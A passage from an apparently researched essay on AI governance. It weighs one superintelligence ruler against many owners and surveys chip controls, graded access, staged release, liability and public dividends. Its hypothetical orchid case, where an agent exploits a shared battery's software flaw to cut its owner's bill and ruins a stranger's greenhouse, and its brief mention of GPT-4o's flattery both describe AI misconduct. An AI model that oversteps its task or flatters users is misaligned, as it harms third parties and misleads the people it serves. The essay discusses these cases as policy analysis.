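Agents might also make oppression more difficult, much as some people say guns do. Civilians with rifles can't defeat a modern army, but they can make it harder for the army to control them. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, doubts that this argument would hold once superintelligence exists. Resistance often works by inspiring others, including soldiers who then refuse to shoot. A ruler with a superintelligence could control what people heard about a protest and wouldn't depend on soldiers. The argument is more convincing for the years before superintelligence, when a ruler would still need power station workers and agents could help those workers organize.

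### One secure ruler or many owners

Herd wrote that essay as part of a debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on the same online forum. They assumed that developers would build a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, and debated whether it would be more dangerous if a few people controlled it or many did. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, until neither wanted further changes.

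Herd argues that people believe power corrupts because they have only seen rulers who could lose it. Kings had reason to be ruthless because a king who fell might be tortured to death along with his family. In his view, the owner of an unrivaled superintelligence would have nothing to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than malice toward others. He writes that secure power "probably purifies", because he expects a secure ruler with an honest, brilliant adviser to become wiser over decades or centuries.

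He uses historical examples to argue that rulers did most of their harm through greed and ignorance. Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money, he writes, though he says he learned everything he knows about the period from two AI models. He also argues that mismanaged famines under dictators killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. In one case, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need serfs and wouldn't believe such a promise.

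Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10%. The worst case is a sadist who holds absolute power permanently. He also worries about a decent ruler who makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it, for example by ignoring the suffering of conscious AI systems.

cousin_it thinks history is a better guide than this. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly during the same years. The ruler was the same, so cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each group. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without forced labor. But the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labor either, cousin_it points out, and that didn't save them. Herd's answer is that the country wanted their land. The disagreement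 then comes down to whether a ruler who could have almost anything would still want something at other people's expense. cousin_it suggests that such a ruler might want to impose a religion, or might prefer newly designed creatures to the people who already exist.

They also disagree about whether a ruler's AI would give honest advice. cousin_it expects rulers to choose an AI that agrees with them, since they have always liked yes-men. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked to, and that a ruler would remember having asked. He concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions. Many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o rewarded flattery without meaning to ask for it, which is some evidence against Herd's view.

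cousin_it cites India as evidence that spreading power helps. Famines killed many millions of people there under British rule. Since independence, India has had deadly food shortages but no famine on that scale. Self-government isn't the only reason, since farming and transport also improved, but elected politicians had a strong reason to get food to hungry voters. Herd could answer that a superintelligence would prevent famines for any ruler who asked, but the ruler would have to care enough to ask.

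A reader of Herd's essay objected that people who torture others for profit are cruel even if they don't enjoy it. If a noble would ruin a serf's life for a small gain, a ruler might do the same for a small amusement. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter, and that a little empathy is enough when generosity requires no sacrifice. This may be right about food and housing, but it is less reassuring about freedom, because a ruler who lets people criticize or leave could lose something that no amount of wealth would replace.

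Herd's optimism also applies mainly to a single ruler with no rivals. If several rulers competed, cousin_it argues, those who spent the least on ordinary people would probably win. Herd agrees that rivals would be more dangerous than one secure ruler. He expects the leading contender to sabotage the others before long, but thinks the United States and China could plausibly advance side by side. In that case, a few people would hold enormous power without the security that is supposed to improve them.

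Herd opposes having many owners because of the many-player prisoner's dilemma, and because defenders would have to stop every new kind of weapon. Preventing attacks might require someone to watch every data center and workshop, and that watcher would hold concentrated power anyway. cousin_it replies that defenses improve too. One person's AI could cure a virus that another person's AI designed, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. The drone example is more convincing, since a cure has to reach people before the virus does.

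In a rough comparison using Herd's numbers, a one-time risk of 5% from a single ruler is about the same as a risk of 0.1% a year for fifty years. By the formula for many owners, the risk from a billion people would stay below 0.1% a year only if each had less than a one in a trillion chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The comparison seems to favor a single ruler, but the 5% is a guess about the psychology of someone in a position nobody has ever held, and it leaves out the struggle to become that ruler.

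Herd says he would be undecided between few and many owners if it weren't for the danger of systems that nobody controls. More people developing superintelligence means more chances for one of them to get alignment wrong. Like the model of racing teams, this argument applies more to having many developers than to having many users.

Both writers would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders. They also agree more about the present than readers of their debate might expect, because Herd thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer. He would like wide access to continue until AI could threaten humanity's existence.

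### Liberty and the people in charge

Michael Dickens shares cousin_it's fear of concentrated power but doesn't think spreading AI widely is worth the risk. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, he imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the program decides to seize power. The president could send the army to capture the data centers, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. If Congress demanded control, DARPA could refuse. Courts, elections and civil liberties would survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it. The argument applies even if the system is aligned and the country is democratic.

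A reader doubted that the head of a superintelligence program would try to seize power, since Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and never tried to take over. But Oppenheimer could not have used a bomb without the army's aircraft and crews. The same reader's better objection is that officials would probably notice the program before it succeeded and take control of it themselves. This would stop the program head but leave the officials with the same power.

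Dickens sees two possible solutions: slow progress with wide access at every stage, or a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to end it, even from its makers. But if the makers gave the superintelligence a mistaken idea of democracy, it would also refuse to let them fix the mistake.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, rejects that second solution. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that an AI in a classified facility would know too little about the outside world to recognize an illegal seizure of power. He is glad that Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, but he wouldn't want an AI to decide to leak secrets. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens so that they can watch the government. He worries that courts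 and legislatures are adopting AI more slowly than the executive branch.

Barak also opposes giving up freedom for complete protection. In *All Watched Over*, he acknowledges that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, when the US government persecuted suspected communists, and that the National Security Agency was fighting real terrorists in Snowden's time. He thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He writes that trying to remove every risk from AI would fail and "will cost us our liberty in the process". He credits America's success to checks and balances rather than the quality of its presidents, and concludes that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence.

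Like Gloria Z, he would accept AI monitors, provided they could report only specified things and no human read the conversations. He wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. This works well for hacking, where there are many attacks to study, but less well for an engineered pandemic.

Barak also argues that if AI is reliable enough to run weapons or train its successor, developers should be able to make it safe for the public. But Nielsen's point about obedient systems applies here, since the danger may come from the user. Barak acknowledges that public models face more kinds of attack, but he thinks failures inside a secret program are more likely to go unnoticed.

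Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears both wide and concentrated control of AI. His 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" warns that people who want to kill on a huge scale have usually lacked the skill, and that AI could supply it. It also warns that governments could use AI to seize or keep power, and that AI companies could too, because they control data centers and millions of people use their models every day. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Barak considers those principles thoughtful but thinks that relying on a model's character to stop such a seizure is "doomed to fail".

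Most of these writers don't say exactly what would change their minds, but their arguments suggest some tests:

| Writer | What the writer fears most | Evidence that should change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | Many owners who can each invent weapons or build a stronger AI | Defenses that work against every kind of attack, or signs that security doesn't make rulers kinder |
| cousin_it | Rulers who neither need nor fear their people | A cheap weapon that could kill most people and that no defense could stop |
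| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies with no reason to invest in people | States that live on AI revenue and still treat people well, without strong democracies |
| Dickens | Whoever controls the first superintelligence | Progress slow enough that older systems together could always stop the newest |
| Barak | Rule by an AI or a small unelected group | Measured dangers that narrow limits and AI monitors fail to contain |
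| Amodei | Mass killing by individuals and seizure of power by governments or companies | A reliable way to prevent one of these dangers without making the other worse |

There are also many possibilities between one ruler and 8 billion owners. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million people should share power if the aim is to reach the best possible future, assuming they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out unfairness and the danger that the worst people would win power, and Forethought thinks including these factors would probably favor a larger number. Even a million powerholders would be about one person in 8,000. Everyone else could still have a capable agent, but they would need some way to choose and remove the people who controlled the systems behind it.

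## Which rules could govern powerful AI in many hands?

American AI safety law so far applies mainly to the companies that train the largest models. Ordinary criminal and civil law covers a person who runs an AI agent, but she doesn't have to get a license or register, insure or label the agent.

California passed SB 53, the first of three similar state laws, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A single Nvidia H100 chip, running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 8,000 years to do that many.

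Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Fines in Illinois and New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which covers nearly every major lab in the world. However, it would be hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets.

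These laws don't regulate owners. Under *California SB 53* (2025), publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a report on the model first. But the state can't recall the weights afterward. Someone who downloads them and spends a few thousand dollars retraining the model uses far too little compute to count as a developer.

The threshold may also miss some of the best models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions.

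Some states are making it harder to regulate owners. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lets the state restrict people's lawful use of their own computers only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have introduced similar measures. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, but a state that wanted to ban a dangerous model from people's homes might struggle to show that the ban was necessary if no one had yet misused the model. A federal ban could override the state law.

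### Open weights and national borders

In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report compares these models to Huawei's network equipment (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

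The committee also reports that withholding a model may only briefly delay the spread of its capabilities. Five months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, an American lab reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute. In South Korea, someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

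Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations. They include a "bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an American open-weight program. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

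These measures could reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws. They would do little about misuse, because criminals wouldn't obey procurement rules and could use American open-weight models just as well. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models. He argues in Meta's August essay that restrictions would leave people with worse AI and centralize control, and that America should instead loosen its own rules on training data.

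In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best weights, people elsewhere would lose many of the strongest models they can run themselves, whatever Congress did.

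### Treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists much as governments keep enriched uranium from them. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need licenses that named the buyers, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from known points. It would also need regular permission to keep working, so a smuggled chip would eventually shut down.

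Labs would also guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and screen their users. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think labs can keep weights from a superpower's spies without crippling their own research. They worry more about publication, because weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction would be "irreversibly proliferated" once published. Their plan for stopping a state from dominating the others relies on its rivals threatening to sabotage its data centers. Those threats might protect other countries, but they wouldn't stop a government from using AI against its own citizens.

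If chips needed permission to run, whoever issued it could stop a harmful AI instance by cutting off its chips, but could also cut off an opposition newspaper's. This is a strong form of Zuckerberg's complaint that restricting capabilities leads to centralization. Dividing control over the permissions would help, for instance by requiring a court to approve each shutdown.

The controls would also have to reach smaller and smaller machines. Sixteen gaming cards can already hold Kimi K2.6. If the hardware needed for the same ability fell sixfold a year, three cards would be enough next year and one the year after. Governments can track shipments to a few hundred data centers much more easily than they can track every gaming computer.

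### Different access for different people

Providers could instead give everyone a capable general agent and reserve the most dangerous abilities for people who need them. A hospital's security engineer who proves where she works might get a model that finds software flaws, but only in the hospital's own systems. A virologist might need her laboratory's approval before she could discuss certain experiments with a model. The provider could withdraw access within minutes if someone misused it.

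By the formula for many owners, if a billion people had a dangerous ability, a 1% total yearly risk of catastrophe would allow each person a one in 100 billion chance of causing one. If only 100,000 verified specialists had the ability, each one's chance could be as high as one in 10 million for the same total risk. But specialists are also more likely to succeed if they try to cause a catastrophe, and some of the scientists in the cases Gounder described might have passed a check.

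Graded access also gives companies a lot of discretion over who counts as a specialist. A self-taught programmer who maintains a small charity's website may need the security tool as much as a bank does, but have no employer to vouch for her. An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals, which would at least keep companies from favoring their own customers. Graded access doesn't work for open-weight models, because everyone who downloads one gets all its abilities.

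### Buying time for defenders

Under Zuckerberg's plan, labs would share unfinished models with the government and send engineers to help it find and fix security flaws. He prefers this "close proactive collaboration" to a fixed review period because he thinks even a month's delay could end America's lead. Officials would see a model early but couldn't block it. He also wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which Meta couldn't do in a private mode that hides who is asking.

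A model may gain some abilities only late in training, so engineers who test an unfinished version might fix every flaw it finds and still miss some that the finished model would find on the day of its release. A short delay between the end of training and release would solve this. The plan also gives a government early access to powerful hacking tools, and an intelligence agency might keep some flaws secret to use them.

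Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, would put more emphasis on preparing for a new ability before it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that once somebody has achieved an ability, AI developers can reproduce it more and more cheaply, so keeping it from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls. She calls the time between the first model with an ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and says governments and companies should use it for work such as repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

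Her approach requires much less policing than chip controls do, and it doesn't depend on stopping the spread forever. But the buffer may be short. Five months, the gap between Mythos and Zhipu's model, is enough to update most phones but few water systems, and no buffer is long enough to prepare for a weapon that has no defense. After the buffer ends, nobody can stop an instance that someone runs at home, so safety depends on the preparations made before then.

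### Releasing each improvement to everyone

Michael Dickens, who fears that whoever controls the first superintelligence will end democracy, suggested in 2026 a way to spread AI without letting its developer pull ahead:

1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve it slightly, so that the new version couldn't defeat all the old ones together.
3. Give everyone the new version.
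4. Repeat.

A developer who kept a new version would face everyone else's older systems and lose. How small the improvements must be depends on the developer's share of the world's compute. The arithmetic is the same as for Zuckerberg's hundredfold gain:

| Developer's share of world compute | Largest improvement before the developer outweighs everyone else | Time to get there if algorithms improve sixfold a year |
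|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9-fold | 15 months |
| 25% | 3-fold | 7 months |
| 40% | 1.5-fold | Under 3 months |

A developer with half the world's compute couldn't safely improve its system at all. The calculation assumes that a billion scattered owners would act together against the developer, but they might not do so in time.

Dickens thinks this plan is less bad than many others, but not good. He gives it perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of preventing the developer from keeping the best system for itself, and doubts that it would help if attacking is easier than defending. Someone would also have to stop developers from moving too fast, which would require a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a remote off switch for data centers. An agreement that strong could instead stop AI development, which he would prefer. A reader suggested adding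 a step in which people look for dangerous uses of the next version and prepare countermeasures before its release.

Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on much the same sharing. But staged release requires slowing all labs, and he wants to avoid slowing the American ones.

### Slowing the labs down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause but wants a law to slow the most dangerous stretch of AI development. Labs would have to assess the risks each time they trained a frontier model or began to use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators working in each lab would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release or a lab's internal training through a defined administrative process.

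His proposed speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future models. If a lab took a year to produce each generation, a 90-day wait would stretch that to 15 months. If AI had cut the time to one month, the same wait would stretch it to four months, so the rule slows a lab proportionally more as its research speeds up. The real effect would be smaller, because the lab could keep working with its previous model during the wait.

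In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate is very uncertain and generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likes the idea but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development now and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

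Who proposed the plan also matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out after Amodei's earlier essay that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's November essay partly answers this. In it he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects could endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

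Amodei's plan could stop a dangerous model before anyone owned a copy, but it wouldn't help with models whose weights people already have. A government that can block internal training can also decide which company leads.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go further. It would outlaw superintelligence, whether owned by individuals or the government, along with any system that has certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. This is the only proposal here that would protect people both from an owner who wants to kill and from one who holds total power, as long as every country with enough compute adopted the same rules.

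Defining what to ban is difficult. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Under a narrower definition, labs could do nearly everything except the last step and wait for the law to change. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

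### Rules for the people who run agents

All these plans control how AI develops or who gets it. If a billion people have agents anyway, someone also has to deal with the smaller harms the agents cause.

Identification would work like a license plate. Each agent would carry a signed credential. A shop or a neighbor would see only a number, but a court could order the issuer to reveal the owner's name. Reid and colleagues' other controls depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including standards for agent identity. A criminal could run an agent without a credential. Banks and websites could refuse to deal with such agents, but that would also shut out honest people who couldn't get a credential.

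Registration would give the government a list of who runs powerful systems. It makes sense for a company with a thousand AI chips, but registering every household's agent would be expensive. The people most likely to misuse AI would also be the least likely to register, and the list would be useful to a future dictator.

Cloud companies are better placed to act, because they can stop an instance on their computers within minutes. The law could require them to verify customers who rent a lot of compute and to shut down an instance if a court orders it. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. A person who rents one agent needn't face the same checks as someone who rents ten thousand. But one person could use stolen identities to pose as many small customers, and cloud companies can't switch off a model that runs on its owner's hardware.

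### An agent kills a stranger's orchids

Suppose Rosa tells her agent to cut her electricity bill. Her town shares a large battery, and the agent exploits a flaw in its software to reserve most of the stored power for her house. On a freezing night, a greenhouse across town loses its heating, and a grower she has never met loses $60,000 worth of orchids.

The grower first has to find out whose agent it was. The battery's records show only that the commands came from a data center. If Rosa uses an ordinary account, a court can order the provider to identify her. If her agent runs in a sealed mode with anonymous credentials, the provider may not know who she is. A required identification number would solve this.

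He can then try to sue several parties. American law on this differs from state to state, and courts have decided few cases about AI agents.

- **Rosa** gave an innocent instruction, so he would probably have to show that she was careless, perhaps because she ignored a warning about letting the agent control other people's equipment. If courts treated her agent like an employee, she could owe him money even if she had done nothing wrong.
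- **The developer** might have to pay if a reasonable change in the agent's design would have prevented the harm. Rosa accepted the developer's terms of service, but the grower didn't.
- **The cloud company** probably owes nothing unless it knew what the agent was doing.
- **The battery company** might share the blame if it had known about the flaw and not fixed it.

Suppose a court finds the developer 50% responsible, Rosa 30% and the battery company 20%. Rosa has only $8,000. The grower recovers much less if Rosa was running an open-weight model that someone anonymous had altered, because he can't find that person and the court may decide that the original developer isn't at fault.

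| | Agent hosted by its developer | Altered open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $30,000 | Nothing |
| Rosa pays | $8,000 of the $18,000 she owes | $8,000 of the $48,000 she owes |
| Battery company pays | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Grower receives | $50,000 | $20,000 |

In the hosted case, some states would let him collect Rosa's unpaid share from the developer. The new AI safety laws wouldn't help him. Illinois's law doesn't give people a new right to sue, and its definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

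Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars. If one agent in 10,000 caused a $60,000 loss each year, covering it would cost each owner about $6 a year, plus the insurer's expenses. The grower would get all his money if the law also made owners liable without proof of carelessness. Insurers could charge more for altered models, which would give owners a reason to use safer ones. Some owners would go uninsured, as some drivers do, so the scheme would also need a fund for their victims.

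*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability is necessary but not enough. One reason, as in the orchid example, is that a victim can recover little when the people responsible are poor or unknown. Catastrophes are a much bigger problem because no insurer could pay for the harm. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so an attack that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion in harm. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

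### A share of one system

People could also benefit from a superintelligence without each having one. A public fund could own part of the companies that run AI and send everyone a dividend, much as Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman similarly suggested that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and that all adult citizens get a portion. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the writing of the law-following AI proposal, had earlier suggested that labs promise to give away much of any enormous profits.

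Suppose AI companies' yearly profits reached a tenth of the world's roughly $110 trillion output, and a global fund owned a fifth of the companies. Each of the world's 8 billion people would get about $275 a year. That would matter a great deal to the poorest but wouldn't replace an American salary.

A dividend can't help anyone build a weapon the way an agent can, and the operator of a single system can stop any harmful use it detects. But the operator would have all the power that Zuckerberg fears, and could stop paying the dividend. Shares don't necessarily bring control either. Meta has many shareholders, but Zuckerberg's essay calls it "a founder-controlled company".

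A stronger version would give people votes as well as money. Citizens chosen by lot, for example, could appoint the operator and approve major changes. This resembles Goertzel's plan for a jointly governed network, but with an equal say for each person. The votes would protect people only if the operator couldn't ignore them, so some other institution would need a way to cut off the operator's electricity or computers. People could still use hosted agents for everyday work without owning the weights.

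### Making society harder to hurt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and more effort to strengthen society's ability to withstand harm, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change.

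Resilience can mean offline backups in a hospital, hand-operated valves in a waterworks, or sewage tests that detect a new disease early. These measures work no matter who owns the AI or which country built it, and most don't require watching anyone's conversations. They would also help against storms, ordinary accidents and natural epidemics, so money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

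Slow institutions are a problem for this approach too. A hospital that takes years to change how it works will also take years to protect itself, while a criminal can use a new agent without waiting for an institution to change. Resilience also can't do much about a permanent dictatorship or an attack that kills most people before they can respond.

Some of these proposals would work well together. For example, compulsory insurance could pay for everyday accidents, while graded access kept the most dangerous abilities away from most people.

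| Proposal | Misuse by owners | Concentration of power | Privacy | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and guarded weights (*Superintelligence Strategy*) | Strong at first, weaker as hardware needs fall | Worse, unless several institutions share the off switch | Requires tracking chips and screening users | Good for data centers, poor for home computers |
| Graded access | Reduces the number of people with dangerous abilities | Gives providers more discretion | Specialists must prove who they are | Good for hosted models, none for open weights |
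| Early government access (Zuckerberg) | Helps if defenders fix flaws in time | Strengthens the government but gives it no veto | Little effect, apart from help for the police | Easy if labs cooperate |
| Adaptation buffers (Toner) | Helps where a defense exists | Labs lead for a limited time | Little effect | The buffer can end whenever another lab catches up |
| Staged equal release (Dickens) | Little help if attack is easier than defense | Strong if every step is small | Requires monitoring data centers | Needs a binding international agreement |
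| Testing and speed limits (Amodei) | Can stop a model before release | Slows the leader but gives the government more power | Affects labs more than users | Practical in the US, but rivals abroad may not follow |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Strong against future systems, weaker against existing ones | Strong if it also binds governments | Depends on how inspectors check compliance | Needs a clear definition and worldwide agreement |
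| Identification, liability and insurance | Pays for ordinary harm but won't deter mass murderers | Little effect | Good if only a court can link a number to a name | Good for hosted agents, weak for altered models at home |
| Shared ownership of one system | Strong, because one operator can stop any instance | Dangerous unless people can replace the operator | The operator may see everything | Easy to pay dividends, hard to guarantee control |
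| Societal resilience (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan) | Limits damage from many kinds of attack | Helps only if courts and elections also grow stronger | Mostly good | Needs no control over AI, but institutions change slowly |
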